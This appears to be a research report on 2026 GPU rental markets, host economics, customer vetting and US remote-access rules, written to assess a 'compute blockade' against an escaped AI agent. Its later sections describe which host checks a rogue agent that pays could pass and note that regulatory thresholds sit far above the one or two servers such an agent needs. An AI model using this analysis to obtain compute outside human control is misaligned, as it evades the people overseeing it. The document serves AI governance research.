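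SpaceX's plan is by far the largest of these. Its 3 gigawatts would power about 1.4 million GB300s, at SemiAnalysis's ratio of roughly 24,000 per 50 megawatts. 钛媒体's *Anthropic要跑？* cites an estimate by the bank Nomura that SpaceX has been Nvidia's largest customer since mid-2026. Nomura expects SpaceX to take 20% to 40% of the NVL72 racks that Nvidia ships in 2027.

SpaceX also rents on unusually short terms. Parekh reports that either side can end its contracts with Anthropic, Google and others on 90 days' notice. A neocloud with a five-year contract will earn money from its machines even if the market falls, but SpaceX could have to find new tenants for a very large number of GPUs within three months. It already needs new tenants for the 50,000 H200s that Anthropic is giving up. SemiAnalysis thinks SpaceX cut its prices early to fill idle machines before Nvidia's next chips arrive in 2027.

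The capacity Chinese customers leave behind could exceed 300 megawatts. *GPU现货积压，租金跌超30%！中国公司合法远程租用位于他国英伟达芯片被堵死* (凤凰网, 2026) cites an industry estimate that renting abroad could cover up to a quarter of China's need for AI computing. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that Nvidia has separately told its partner clouds that at least 51% of their business must be non-Chinese.

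Not all of those GPUs will be rented again, though. *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reports that sellers put thousands of B300s up for sale after the rule came out. Some of the sellers are in Shenzhen, and one told reporters that he also sells to Russians and Iranians. Chips sold that way may never return to the open rental market.

Chip shipments are also growing. In June, JPMorgan forecast that 23.3 million AI chips would ship in 2027, and by October it had raised the forecast to 26.4 million, as 钛媒体's *摩根大通：2027年定制AI芯片出货量占比或超越GPU* reported. That would be 62% more than the June estimate for 2026.

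But most of that growth is in custom chips such as Google's TPUs, which companies design for their own use or for a few large customers. JPMorgan expects custom chips to make up 56% of shipments in 2027. 李's *摩根大通：定制芯片2027年出货占比将超GPU，博通TPU“供应链隐身”不代表订单存疑* gives the bank's 2026 figure as 41%. Combining these forecasts implies about 9.6 million GPUs in 2026 and 11.6 million in 2027, an increase of only about a fifth. The calculation is rough because the forecasts date from different months, and it doesn't account for newer GPUs doing more work than old ones. Custom chips could also free up GPUs if labs move their work onto them and let their GPU contracts lapse.

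### The case against a glut

SemiAnalysis thinks prices fell in November because there was enough supply for normal trading to resume, not because demand was weak. The earlier prices, in its view, came from a market with very few deals. That is plausible, but machines could still sit idle in 2027, because extra supply can cause that even if demand doesn't fall. The surplus of 2024 also began with late deliveries.

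Rental prices are still well above where they were in the spring. 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%* cites Silicon Data figures showing that B200 prices rose between May and November by 28% on the spot market, 22% for one-year contracts and 14% for two-year contracts. The smaller rise in longer contracts may mean that renters and providers expect some of the increase to fade, but these prices don't indicate a glut.

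JPMorgan's chip analysts see no general sign of a peak either. According to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Finds No Broad Peak Signal Across Semiconductor Cycle* (2026), they estimate that cloud companies hold only two to three weeks' worth of AI chips in stock, and they expect no meaningful additions to capacity before early 2028. The low stocks show that cloud companies are installing chips about as fast as they get them, but a rental glut depends on whether customers use the installed chips, which stock levels don't measure.

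A shortage of electricity could also delay the glut. SemiAnalysis argued in October that the industry already had somewhat too many GPUs for the available data centres, according to 金融界's *SemiAnalysis：现在GPU过剩 2028年数据中心就过剩了* (2026). GPUs were easier to get than the power to run them. The surplus GPUs can't be rented until they are installed at a site with power. The firm thinks there could be too many data centres by 2028, which would allow more of those GPUs to be used.

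The biggest disagreement is about how fast demand will grow. SemiAnalysis's founder, Dylan Patel, argued in July that computing power will always be scarce, because each new generation of models can do so many more useful tasks that demand outgrows supply. 龙 reports this in *SemiAnalysis创始人：推理或超越石油成全球最大市场，2040年太空数据中心将主导全球算力*, along with Patel's estimate that the cost of running a model of a given quality falls about sixtyfold a year. If that estimate is right, a fixed amount of work would soon need very few GPUs, so demand would have to grow enormously to keep the existing ones busy.

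Parekh points out that between late August and late November 2026, Anthropic's token prices fell 49% while B200 rents rose by almost as much. Cheaper AI seems to have increased usage so much that GPUs became more expensive. Three months of data can't show that this will continue through 2027, especially with much more supply on the way.

Industry leaders disagree too. In October Musk predicted that many of the world's 200 or more neoclouds would fail or merge. Huang replied that demand for them had exceeded expectations and that their funding problems would pass (Liang, 2026, *Elon Musk, Jensen Huang clash over neocloud survival*). Neither is neutral, since Musk's company competes with the neoclouds and Huang's sells them chips. SpaceX is adding more supply for 2027 than any other company, but it is short of machines now. Musk is trying to rent GB300s for its chatbot, Grok, and wants only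 ones that are already running.

Forecasts of this market have a poor record. In 2025 most observers expected H100 rents to keep falling, but rents started to rise a few months later. A general glut in 2027 is possible but far from certain. A surplus limited to small clusters and older chips seems more likely, since that is where SpaceX cut prices and where the returned H200s are. A customer with little money and no reputation would also look for a machine in that part of the market.

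## Why does an idle GPU push its owner to accept almost any customer?

An idle GPU costs its owner almost as much as a busy one, because most of the cost is the purchase price. An owner with no better offer gains from any rent above the running cost, which for an H100 is roughly $0.10 to $0.32 an hour. During the glut, hosts cut prices, auctioned spare GPU time and rented without long commitments. There is much less evidence that they accepted customers they would otherwise have turned away, and in 2026 a shortage let them choose their customers.

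### What an empty machine costs

An H100's sunk cost, the money its owner has already spent and can't get back, is much larger than its running cost, which arises only while the machine is in use. Cheah put the sunk cost at $50,000 or more per installed GPU, excluding electricity and cooling. That is compatible with SemiAnalysis's figure from the same month of $256,000 to $270,000 for a server with eight H100s, or about $33,000 per GPU, before networking, storage and installation.

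Over five years, or 43,800 hours, $50,000 comes to $1.14 an hour if customers rent the GPU all the time. If they rent it 60% of the time, each rented hour has to bring in $1.90.

In *GPU Cloud Economics Explained*, Patel and Nishball (2023) estimate that an H100 server costs $7,025 a month in capital and $1,871 in hosting, which includes space and power. These figures equal $1.20 and $0.32 per GPU-hour. They call the model simplified and warn that real costs vary widely. For a server without GPUs, they put capital at $301 a month and hosting at $220. Hosting is 42% of the cost of that server but only 21% of the cost of a GPU server, so the owner of a GPU server saves relatively little by leaving it idle.

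Even $0.32 probably overstates the saving, because a host that leases data centre space pays for it whether or not the machine is in use. Electricity is the main cost that falls when the machine is idle. A reader commented at Latent Space, the newsletter that published Cheah's article, that an H100 draws nearly a kilowatt. At $0.10 per kilowatt-hour, that is about $0.10 an hour. It rises to $0.14 in a data centre that needs 40% more power for cooling and transmission, an overhead that Patel and Nishball considered typical of leased sites.

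The table shows the monthly result for one eight-GPU server at different rents, using Patel and Nishball's costs. It assumes the owner pays no hosting cost when the server is empty, which makes leaving it empty look better than it is.

| Rent per GPU-hour | Monthly rent | After hosting costs | After hosting and capital costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | $0 | $0 | –$7,025 |
| $0.50 | $2,920 | $1,049 | –$5,976 |
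| $1.00 | $5,840 | $3,969 | –$3,056 |
| $1.50 | $8,760 | $6,889 | –$136 |
| $2.00 | $11,680 | $9,809 | $2,784 |

At $1 an hour, the owner loses about $3,000 a month, but would lose more than twice as much if the server sat empty. The owner could sell the server instead, though a glut that lowers rents probably lowers second-hand prices too.

### What a host needs to charge to make a profit

An owner needs a much higher rent to earn back the purchase price. Cheah calculated in 2024 that the buyer of a new H100 needed an on-demand price above $1.65 an hour to avoid a loss, and above $2.85 to do better than the stock market. For both figures, Cheah assumed that the GPU lasts five years, that customers rent it every hour of that time, and that the price gradually falls to half its starting level.

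The arithmetic supports the $1.65 threshold. If the price falls in a straight line, it averages $1.24 an hour, and the GPU earns about $54,200 over five years. Electricity at $0.10 an hour costs $4,400, which leaves almost exactly the $50,000 the owner spent.

The $2.85 threshold looks too high on the same assumptions. The owner would receive about $89,000 after electricity, with the largest payments in the first year, which is an annual return of about 26%. Cheah puts the return at barely above 10%, which is roughly what you get if you treat all the money as arriving at the end of year five.

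However, he assumes full utilisation, which he himself calls unreasonable and which makes the investment look better than it is. If customers rent the GPU about 72% of the time, the return at $2.85 does come to 10%, before the host pays for space and staff. The threshold is therefore a fair guide for a host whose machines are sometimes idle.

New hosts in late 2024 had little room between these limits. At a starting price of $2, an owner would have to rent out the GPU about 82% of the time to recover the $50,000. Cheah thought new clusters risked losing money below $2.25, depending on their running costs, and might not find enough customers at $3 or more.

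Older chips can be profitable to rent out even at a very low price. Some small hosts charged $0.40 an hour for an A100. A host that bought its A100s in 2020 had already had five years to earn back the purchase price, which works out to about $0.57 an hour per GPU over that time, so it could charge $0.40 and make money. TrendForce reports a break-even price of $4 an hour, but that figure appears to come from dividing $199,000, the launch price of a server with eight A100s, by the hours in five years.

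### Why a host might still refuse

A host with many customers can earn less by cutting its public price. Suppose it has 1,000 GPUs and rents out 800 of them at $2.50 an hour each, earning $2,000 an hour. If it fills the other 200 by charging everyone $1.50, its hourly income falls to $1,500. If it can rent those 200 at $1.50 while existing customers keep paying $2.50, its income rises to $2,300. This gives big hosts a reason to sell spare time through auctions, spot rental or resale sites without changing their advertised rates.

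Hyperscalers may have kept their prices high to protect revenue from existing customers. A reader of Cheah's article noted that Amazon, Microsoft and Google were still charging more than $4 per H100-hour on three-year commitments and more than $10 on demand. The owner of a single idle server has no existing customers, so it doesn't have this reason to avoid cutting its price.

A risky customer can also cost the owner more than the rent brings in. Suppose a stranger wants one server for a week at $2 per GPU-hour. If the server would otherwise be empty, the owner gains about $2,260 after hosting costs. If a bad customer would cost the owner an illustrative $50,000 in unpaid bills, damage and legal trouble, accepting the stranger makes financial sense when the chance of them being a bad customer is below about 4.5%.

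If another customer is waiting and would pay the same, the owner gains nothing by choosing the stranger, so even a tiny risk is reason enough to refuse. In an oversupplied market, refusing may leave the GPU idle and earning nothing, so owners could become less choosy even if the stranger is just as risky as before. Owners may not reason this carefully, and some would refuse a suspicious customer at any price.

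### Which hosts were under the most pressure?

Late buyers had the hardest time recovering their money. Someone who bought an H100 in early 2023 and rented it out continuously at $4.70 an hour could recover $50,000 in about 15 months, ignoring running costs. At $2 an hour, it would take almost three years, or nearly five at 60% utilisation. The lowest rent worth accepting for an idle GPU depends on running costs, so it is the same for early and late buyers. But late buyers are more likely to be short of cash and unable to wait for a better offer.

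Companies subletting clusters they had reserved had even less to lose from a low price. If their prepaid contract also covered power, another customer would cost them almost nothing. A cluster of 64 servers, the top of Cheah's typical range, represents more than $25 million of equipment at $50,000 per GPU, so some of these resellers had a lot of money to recover.

Older hosts had protected themselves better. According to Cheah, they pushed for the long, prepaid contracts of 2023 because many remembered how GPU rents had collapsed after an earlier cryptocurrency boom. A host with such a contract keeps its money even if the machines sit idle, so finding work for them is the customer's problem.

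A host with loan payments due every month can't leave machines empty until prices recover, and small neoclouds usually pay more to borrow than large ones, according to SemiAnalysis. Feeley (2026) argues in *Are the Neoclouds Done?* that GPUs pledged as security lose value faster than hosts repay the loans, so hosts may be unable to refinance. He cites the fall in H100 rents up to October 2025. Rents then rose for most of 2026, so his argument fits the glut better than the period since.

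Debt can also make a host more selective. Most banks want a creditworthy tenant before they lend, so a heavily indebted neocloud may have committed its best clusters to one large customer for years. The pressure to accept unknown customers then applies to its remaining machines.

Individual owners on marketplaces are probably the most exposed to a month without a customer, because someone with only one server earns no rental income while it is idle. Their running costs are lower if they keep the machine at home or in a cheap building. This is an inference from their size, as there is no good evidence on how much they have borrowed or how long their machines stay idle.

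### What hosts did to fill their machines

Hosts' best-documented response to idle GPUs was to cut prices and sell smaller amounts of time, as in the auctions of August 2024. Cheah began receiving emails offering H100s, and he names Together AI, SF Compute, Runpod and Vast.ai among the companies reselling unused capacity. Some resellers set a fixed rate, while others used auctions or open listings. Cheah's own company rented GPUs through Amazon's spot service and from smaller hosts such as TensorDock and Runpod instead of buying hardware.

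Providers also competed hard for larger customers. Patel and colleagues described a buyers' market in March 2025, with about 100 GPU clouds competing for mostly the same customers. They noticed that the companies in their lowest rating category were often the ones sending AI-generated advertisements in bulk.

SemiAnalysis describes venture capital funds that set up clusters and rented out 512 or 1,000 GPUs for short periods at well below the usual rate, in exchange for shares in the customer's company. But the funds served only companies they had invested in or were otherwise connected to, so cheap, flexible rental was not always open to everyone.

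I found no good evidence that the glut led hosts to introduce free credits or new payment methods, though both would be obvious ways to attract small customers. Cloud companies were giving credits to start-ups long before the glut. Hourly rental also predates it, although the glut made many more H100s available by the hour.

Hosts scrambled for customers. SemiAnalysis recalls that before late 2025 they prioritised utilisation, and TrendForce reports that GPU rental companies were barely breaking even. These reports don't show which customers hosts turned away, and a host can halve its price and still require a company name, a working card and a phone call.

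Some evidence suggests that not every host was scrambling for customers. Cheah complained in 2024 that most hosts showed their full prices only after the customer had logged in or asked for a quote. According to SemiAnalysis, Together AI and Crusoe charged more than their competitors because their clusters worked properly from the start. Because they competed on quality, they had less need to accept any customer. Resellers and small hosts probably did scramble for customers, but that doesn't describe the whole market well.

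### Did the glut drive hosts out of business?

The best-documented changes of ownership among hosts in 2025 and 2026 are takeovers and mergers, and most don't look like rescues. If hosts had been desperate, many would probably have failed.

Voltage Park, a San Francisco host with a large stock of H100s, bought TensorDock in March 2025, according to PrivSource's *Lightning AI Merges with Voltage Park to Create an AI-Native Cloud* (2026). TensorDock ran a marketplace, so Voltage Park may have wanted another way to reach small customers during the glut. The deal could also have been a rescue, though nothing shows that TensorDock was failing.

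In January 2026 Voltage Park merged with Lightning AI, which makes software for building and running AI models. The law firm Latham & Watkins (2026), which advised Voltage Park, valued the combined company at more than $2.5 billion. Voltage Park's merger announcement gives annualised revenue of over $500 million, up from $18 million in 2024. Companies choose flattering numbers for such announcements, but growth on that scale is hard to reconcile with a forced sale.

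By the middle of the year, some neoclouds were strong enough to buy other companies. The London neocloud Nscale agreed to pay about $1.65 billion for Anyscale, which makes software for spreading AI work over many machines (Dina, 2026, *Nscale buys Anyscale for about $1.65bn to move up the AI stack*).

The number of hosts kept rising too. *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026) tracked 323 providers in September 2026, up from 209 the previous November. Some of the increase may come from a more thorough search, and the total can rise even if some companies closed. Still, these figures show little sign of a wave of failures.

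The most serious financial trouble came during the shortage. CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, had about $50 billion of debt in October 2026, and analysts expected it to lose $2.13 billion that year on revenue of nearly $13 billion. BNN Bloomberg's *CoreWeave shares, bonds slide further as AI debt fears mount* (2026) reports that the yield on some of its bonds passed 16%. The cost of insuring its debt implied a 63% chance of default within five years, up from about 30% a year earlier. The 63% figure is probably too high, because sellers of such insurance also charge for taking on uncertainty.

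CoreWeave had plenty of customers. EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Shares Fall 25% While Credit Swaps Top 1,000 Basis Points* (2026) reports that management said the company's $104 billion of contracted future revenue could cover its debt commitments. Part of that revenue depends on CoreWeave having enough capacity and delivering the service. A host can therefore be in financial danger even when its machines are full, and taking a few more small customers would do little to help.

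Several commentators expect failures to follow. Musk wrote in October that lenders had "almost entirely shut off access to money" for companies without substantial income from outside AI data centres. Woollacott (2026), in *Neocloud market set for brutal consolidation, Elon Musk warns*, reported his prediction alongside news that SpaceX had secured $40 billion of funding, so his own company had avoided the problem. クラウド Watch's *需要は強いのに売られるネオクラウド 80％超が独立維持は困難との予測も* (2026) cites a forecast that more than 80% of neoclouds will struggle to stay independent. If rents fell while credit was scarce, hosts would have more reason to accept doubtful customers than in 2024.

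### How hosts gained the upper hand in 2026

Because hosts had no idle machines, they could set the terms. SemiAnalysis reports that they negotiated higher prices, larger upfront payments and longer contracts, with start and end dates that suited their own schedules. Customers signing for four years or more agreed to pay over 20% in advance, which had been unusual for contracts that long. That was still less than the 50% to 100% that Cheah reports from the 2023 shortage.

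Hosts could also choose their customers. SemiAnalysis describes neoclouds taking their time to choose the best group of clients for each cluster. Some of the largest stopped renting out single servers. Even a customer who wanted eight servers had trouble, because half the hosts SemiAnalysis asked were sold out. Hosts were probably selective to save effort and earn more money rather than to keep out dangerous customers, but it would still have been harder for an anonymous customer to rent a single server.

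A one-year H100 contract cost about $2.65 by May 2026, up 36% in a year, according to Measured AI's *Neoclouds*. In September, Nanos and colleagues wrote that GPU supply had "gone to zero". They also found that Nebius could consistently charge new AI labs more than other hosts did.

SpaceX had trouble connecting Colossus 1, one of its Memphis sites, to its other data centres because of network delays and mismatched chips. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that SpaceX still rented the site to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. In a glut, SpaceX might have had to divide such a site among many smaller customers.

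By late November, SpaceX had more reason to look for new customers. 凤凰网's *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商”* (2026) reports that Anthropic supplied almost a third of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue. Anthropic is due to pay $3.1 billion a month from December, once SpaceX has delivered all the contracted capacity, but the contract can end at short notice from early 2027.

The 50,000 H200s that Anthropic is giving up would bring in $6 million a day at the $5 per GPU-hour SpaceX is asking. SpaceX began offering them months before they became free, so it clearly wants to avoid leaving them idle. But a stranger renting one server for a week at that rate would pay only $6,720, about a thousandth of the cluster's daily income. A host this large needs big tenants and gains very little from lowering its standards for small ones. Someone with only two or three servers might need that $6,720 to make a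 profit that month.

### Subletting in a glut and in a shortage

Renters sublet GPUs in both kinds of market, for different reasons. During the glut, they were trying to recover money. A start-up that had committed to pay $4 an hour for machines it no longer needed could sublet them at $2 and halve its loss.

During the shortage, renters could profit by subletting. A company that signed a one-year contract in October 2025 at $1.70 an hour per GPU could have sublet the machines in March 2026 at the new rate of $2.35. The $0.65 difference comes to about $3,800 a month for each eight-GPU server. SemiAnalysis joked about "Neocloud slumlords" but gave no estimate of how common subletting was.

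Subletting weakens a host's control over who uses its servers. A neocloud that refuses to rent out single servers may have a tenant that does, perhaps without the neocloud knowing who the users are. The tenant must pay rent whether or not it uses the machines, so it has the same reason as an owner of idle GPUs to accept a stranger.

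## What do GPU hosts check before they rent?

Hosts mainly check whether a new customer can pay. Someone renting one server by the hour usually needs a verified email address and a working card, and some hosts also check identity. Hosts ban certain uses, such as hacking and cryptocurrency mining, but rarely seem to ask what a customer plans to run. A US rule of November 2026 requires some hosts to find out who owns their customers, but it targets companies based in embargoed countries rather than AI agents.

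### What a new customer has to provide

On the marketplace Vast.ai, customers verify an email address and then buy at least $5 of credit, by card or through a cryptocurrency payment service. Their machines stop when the credit runs out. Google has similar basic requirements for new customers, who verify an email address and add a card or another payment method, depending on the country, according to Google Cloud's *Add, remove, or update a payment method*.

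Hyperscalers such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google have an extra control: they have long capped how much of each kind of machine an account can use. These quotas often start at zero for the most powerful GPUs, so a new customer has to apply for more and may have to explain why. Amazon has also long asked new customers for a phone number.

Smaller companies vary more. DigitalOcean, a general cloud company that also rents out GPUs, accepts cards and PayPal. The neocloud Genesis Cloud takes major credit cards but not, by default, prepaid ones, as Panchal explains in *Payment Method Requirements for Genesis Cloud Services*. Runpod takes cards, and it takes cryptocurrency once the customer has completed any required KYC. Businesses can pay Runpod by invoice only for transactions over $5,000, and they must contact the sales team to arrange it.

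Latitude.sh, which rents out whole servers, limits what new accounts can do until it has verified them. Its *Verifying your account* lists two steps: adding a valid credit card and completing a further check, for example through Stripe Identity, which examines identity documents. These steps apply to accounts in general, not specifically to GPU rental.

Other hosts' terms only partly show what they check. Fluidstack's *Acceptable Use* policy binds the person or company named in an order, so this neocloud has at least a name for each customer. Under TensorDock's *Terms of Service*, anyone who signs up on behalf of a company declares that they have the authority to do so. TensorDock's *Acceptable Use Policy* also bans false identities.

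| Host | Type | What a new customer provides | Date of page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | Hyperscaler | Verified email address; card or other local payment method | Undated |
| DigitalOcean | General cloud | Card or PayPal account | Undated |
| Latitude.sh | Server host | Credit card and a further verification step | Undated |
| Genesis Cloud | Neocloud | Credit card that supports an extra check by the bank | 28 April 2025 |
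| Runpod | Neocloud | Card, or cryptocurrency after any required KYC; sales contact for invoices | Undated |
| Fluidstack | Neocloud | Name of a person or company on an order | Undated |
| Vast.ai | Marketplace | Verified email address; at least $5 in advance | Undated |
| TensorDock | Marketplace | Agreement to rules that ban false identities | 27 June 2024 |

Six of the eight pages are undated, so the table can't show whether hosts changed their requirements between the glut and the shortage. TensorDock's policy predates its sale to Voltage Park. The eight hosts are also a small, unsystematic sample of a market with more than 300 providers.

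The table mostly describes customers who sign up through a website. If a customer negotiates a contract instead, the host will want to know whether they can keep paying. Its sales staff will probably also ask what the customer plans to run, if only to recommend the right machines.

### What the checks are for

A card check protects the host from unpaid bills. DigitalOcean says it may ask the bank to confirm that it issued the card and can authorise charges. Genesis Cloud places a temporary hold of $1 on the card, and Latitude.sh places one of $5. The hold shows the card works, but not that the person using it is the cardholder.

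Genesis Cloud deals with that gap by accepting only cards with 3D Secure, a system in which the bank asks the cardholder to approve the payment, often in a banking app. Panchal says this is "to prevent fraud". If a thief rents GPUs with a stolen card, the real owner can dispute the charge, and the host may have to refund GPU time it has already supplied.

Hosts can also limit how much a new customer spends before anyone notices a problem. By default, Runpod limits each account to $80 an hour across everything it rents, or $1,920 a day. Runpod says this protects customers from unexpected charges, but it presumably also limits Runpod's loss if a payment turns out to be bad.

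A limit in dollars allows more GPUs when rents are low. At the late-November price of $2.95 an hour, $80 pays for 27 H100s, and at the $2 price during the glut it pays for 40. Either is more than the one or two servers a strong model needs. Such a limit can prevent a large unpaid bill, but it isn't designed to keep a single copy of a model off the host's machines.

Payment in advance removes most of the risk of an unpaid bill, so a marketplace that stops a customer's machine when the credit runs out has less commercial reason to find out who the customer is. Identity checks on cryptocurrency payments probably come from the anti-money-laundering rules that payment companies follow. Runpod uses outside payment processors, so the processor may hold a customer's identity documents while Runpod sees only that the payment went through.

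Cryptocurrency mining explains several of the other restrictions. Both TensorDock and Fluidstack ban it unless they have given written permission. Mining turns computing directly into money, so it attracts people who got GPU time with a stolen card or free credits. An honest customer would rarely make a profit, because the rent usually costs more than the coins are worth. The bans remain, although the problem has probably shrunk since Ethereum stopped using GPUs for mining in 2022.

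Checking phone numbers and identity documents makes it harder for one person to open many accounts or come back after a ban. Latitude.sh says its checks are for security and to avoid abuse. Quotas also help a hyperscaler ration scarce GPUs. Runpod has good reason to send customers who want invoices to its sales team, because it has to trust them to pay later.

Most of these checks would therefore do little to stop a rogue AI agent that could pay. Hosts use them to catch customers who won't pay or who will cause trouble for other users, so an agent that paid and caused no trouble would look like a good customer. Identity checks are the main exception, because an AI agent has no passport or bank account of its own and would have to involve or impersonate a person. A host that introduced identity checks to stop fraud could obstruct an agent by accident.

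### What hosts' rules say about use

Hosts rely on written rules more than on questions at sign-up. TensorDock bans malware, unauthorised access to other systems, fraud, fake accounts and impersonation. It also bans concealing one's identity, but the examples it gives are false return addresses and IP addresses, so that clause seems aimed at people who disguise network attacks.

TensorDock's policy doesn't mention AI systems as customers. Its closest rule is a ban on "automated inauthentic activity", listed alongside spam and fake accounts. An agent that rented a server under an invented name would probably break several of the policy's rules, but TensorDock would have to discover it first. The company reserves the right to investigate violations but accepts no obligation to do so.

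The rules would be more useful once a host has been warned about a customer. TensorDock can suspend or close an account on suspicion of a violation, even an unintentional one, and can block the customer's traffic. If other hosts have similar terms, they could cut off a rogue agent without changing their contracts.

### Who knows the customer on a marketplace?

A marketplace has the customer's email address and some record of how they paid, but the machine's owner may never learn the customer's name. TensorDock, for example, uses separate contracts for customers and owners.

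Vast.ai has no established way for owners to message customers. It also requires owners to keep a machine available until the end date of every rental on it. An owner who became suspicious of a customer would therefore have to report them to Vast.ai or break the agreement by switching off the machine.

Vast.ai's *Security FAQ* describes vetting data centres, but not the people who rent from them. The company's "Secure Cloud" label marks data centres with certified security and professional staff. Individual GPU owners may have weaker security, and Vast.ai advises customers with sensitive data to encrypt it. This advice suggests that owners could read unencrypted files, so some might be able to find out what a customer is running, but not who the customer is.

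The marketplace may know little about what customers run on the GPUs. Aethir, which rents out GPUs from many owners, puts a program on each owner's machine that measures how busy the processors are, how much memory is in use, and the GPU's temperature and fan speed. The program doesn't inspect the customer's files, work or network traffic. Its readings show when a GPU is working hard, but they could look much the same for a rogue agent as for an ordinary chatbot.

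Hosts have good reasons not to monitor customers' work more closely. Customers put trade secrets and personal data on rented machines, and many would leave a host that read that data. Checking identity at sign-up is less intrusive than monitoring the work, which may be why most regulatory proposals start with identity checks.

If a tenant sublets its GPUs, the host may not know who is using them, because the tenant has to disclose its users only if its contract with the host requires it. TensorDock bans customers from reselling access without written permission, but it can enforce the ban only if it notices the resale. Subletting through a marketplace involves four parties: the host, the tenant, the marketplace and the user. A host warned about a rogue agent could therefore search its customer list and find only the tenant, which might be a respectable start-up.

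### How well do the checks work?

No published audit or survey appears to have measured how compute providers vet their customers. SemiAnalysis has rated many GPU clouds, but its ratings assess service quality for buyers. There are no reliable figures for how many hosts ask for identity documents, how often they refuse a customer, or how many false identities they catch.

A host's published requirements can overstate or understate what it checks. It may ask for a company's details and never verify them. It may also use fraud-detection software that rejects customers on grounds the host keeps secret, because disclosing them would help fraudsters. The table shows what hosts say they require, which is weaker evidence than a test of which customers they accept.

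### Proposals for stronger customer checks

The US government first planned identity checks for cloud customers in January 2021, because foreign hackers were renting American servers. President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose rules that would make US cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers.

Egan and Heim (2023) applied the idea to AI in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. They proposed that the government require providers to identify customers who use very large amounts of computing power, keep records on them and report those who seem high-risk. The government would adjust the threshold over time so that it covered only developers of the most advanced models. They saw the scheme as having an advantage over controls on chip sales, because a host can suspend a customer's access at any time.

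Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, described a broader role for compute providers, who would keep records, secure AI systems, verify what customers were doing and act against those who broke the rules. The paper argues that a provider can estimate how much computing a customer has used, and whether the customer is training a large model or running one, without reading confidential data. Providers already have access to much of the necessary information.

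Both proposals focus on the development of powerful models, which takes thousands of GPUs. An escaped agent that needs only a server or two would fall far below their thresholds. Knowing that a customer is running a model rather than training one wouldn't help much either, since so many customers do the same. Barnett and colleagues suggest that providers demand proof of a human behind each account, which is closer to what a compute blockade would need.

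In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required US cloud companies and their foreign resellers to collect foreign customers' names, addresses, payment details and IP addresses, and to report any who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. Companies would have had to ask every customer to find out which ones were foreign. The department had not adopted the rule by January 2025, when President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, one of the two orders the rule was based on.

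That same month, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited exports of AI chips to most countries. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* puts the standard limit at about 50,000 high-end GPUs per country. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally withdrew it in November 2026.

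Customer checks did become part of US export policy in a narrower form. Since January 2026, companies applying for a licence to sell H200s to China have had to describe the buyer's KYC procedures to the US government, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. The procedures must prevent remote use by barred parties or for certain military purposes. Applicants must also list intended remote users in China, Belarus, Cuba and some other countries.

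### What US law has required since November 2026

The main US requirement is now an interim final rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which is aimed at companies based in embargoed countries rather than AI agents. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies based in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. Companies with an ultimate parent there count too. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), "significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), a measure of chip capacity, at one data centre or a linked group. Data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip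 factories must carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including on direct and indirect ownership. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, and data centres that already served such companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

The text of the rule covers data centres "wherever located", and its application depends on where the customer or its parent company is based. A data centre in Europe that rents a large cluster to a Chinese company could therefore need a licence. However, Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reported that the rule restricts exports to data centres in embargoed countries. The bureau exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops use to suggest products.

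This is a substantial change in policy. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the bureau had treated cloud computing capacity as outside its export rules since January 2009. A data centre could let a foreign company use chips remotely even if US law barred shipping the same chips to that company.

The threshold is much too high to affect a newly escaped agent. Perkins Coie equates 790,000,000 TPP with roughly 50,000 high-end GPUs, so the threshold of 12,000,000 TPP is about 760 GPUs, or 95 eight-GPU servers. Two servers would provide about 2% of that. At the late-November H100 price, renting 760 GPUs would cost nearly $54,000 a day.

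Small hosts will often fall outside the rule for the same reason. An owner with ten servers can't reach the threshold alone, and one more paying customer makes the most difference to a host that small. Larger hosts may have to ask even small customers where they are based, because Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider keeping computing for companies from embargoed countries separate. Asking about a company's headquarters and owners might expose a shell company with a suspicious address, but it doesn't establish whether a person is in charge of the account.

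## Do sellers vet less when they compete for customers?

Sellers probably do vet less when they compete for customers, but the effect is small in the best-studied comparable market, and there is hardly any direct evidence from GPU rental. Idle machines give a host a reason to accept riskier customers, but in November 2026 chip sellers and US export rules required some GPU hosts to check customers more closely just as machines were becoming available.

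### When does it pay to refuse a customer?

It pays a host to refuse a doubtful customer if the expected loss from accepting them is greater than the rent it expects to lose by refusing. As a formula, the host refuses if:

q × H > (1 − r) × (P − c) × T

Here q is the chance that the customer is bad, and H is the loss the host itself would bear if the customer is bad. P is the price per GPU-hour and c is the running cost, so P − c is what the host gains by renting out a GPU for an hour instead of leaving it idle. T is the number of GPU-hours the customer wants, and r is the chance that the host could rent the machine to someone else at once, so 1 − r is the chance that a refusal leaves it idle.

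Suppose a stranger wants to rent an eight-GPU server for 30 days, or 5,760 GPU-hours. Running the server costs the host $0.15 per GPU-hour, and a bad customer would cost the host $20,000. In a glut, when the price is $2 per GPU-hour and the host has a 20% chance of finding another customer immediately, refusing costs the host an expected $8,525. That is 43% of $20,000, so the host should refuse only if it thinks the stranger is more than 43% likely to be bad. In a shortage, when the price is $2.95 and the chance of finding another customer is 95%, refusing costs an expected $806, and the threshold falls to about 4%.

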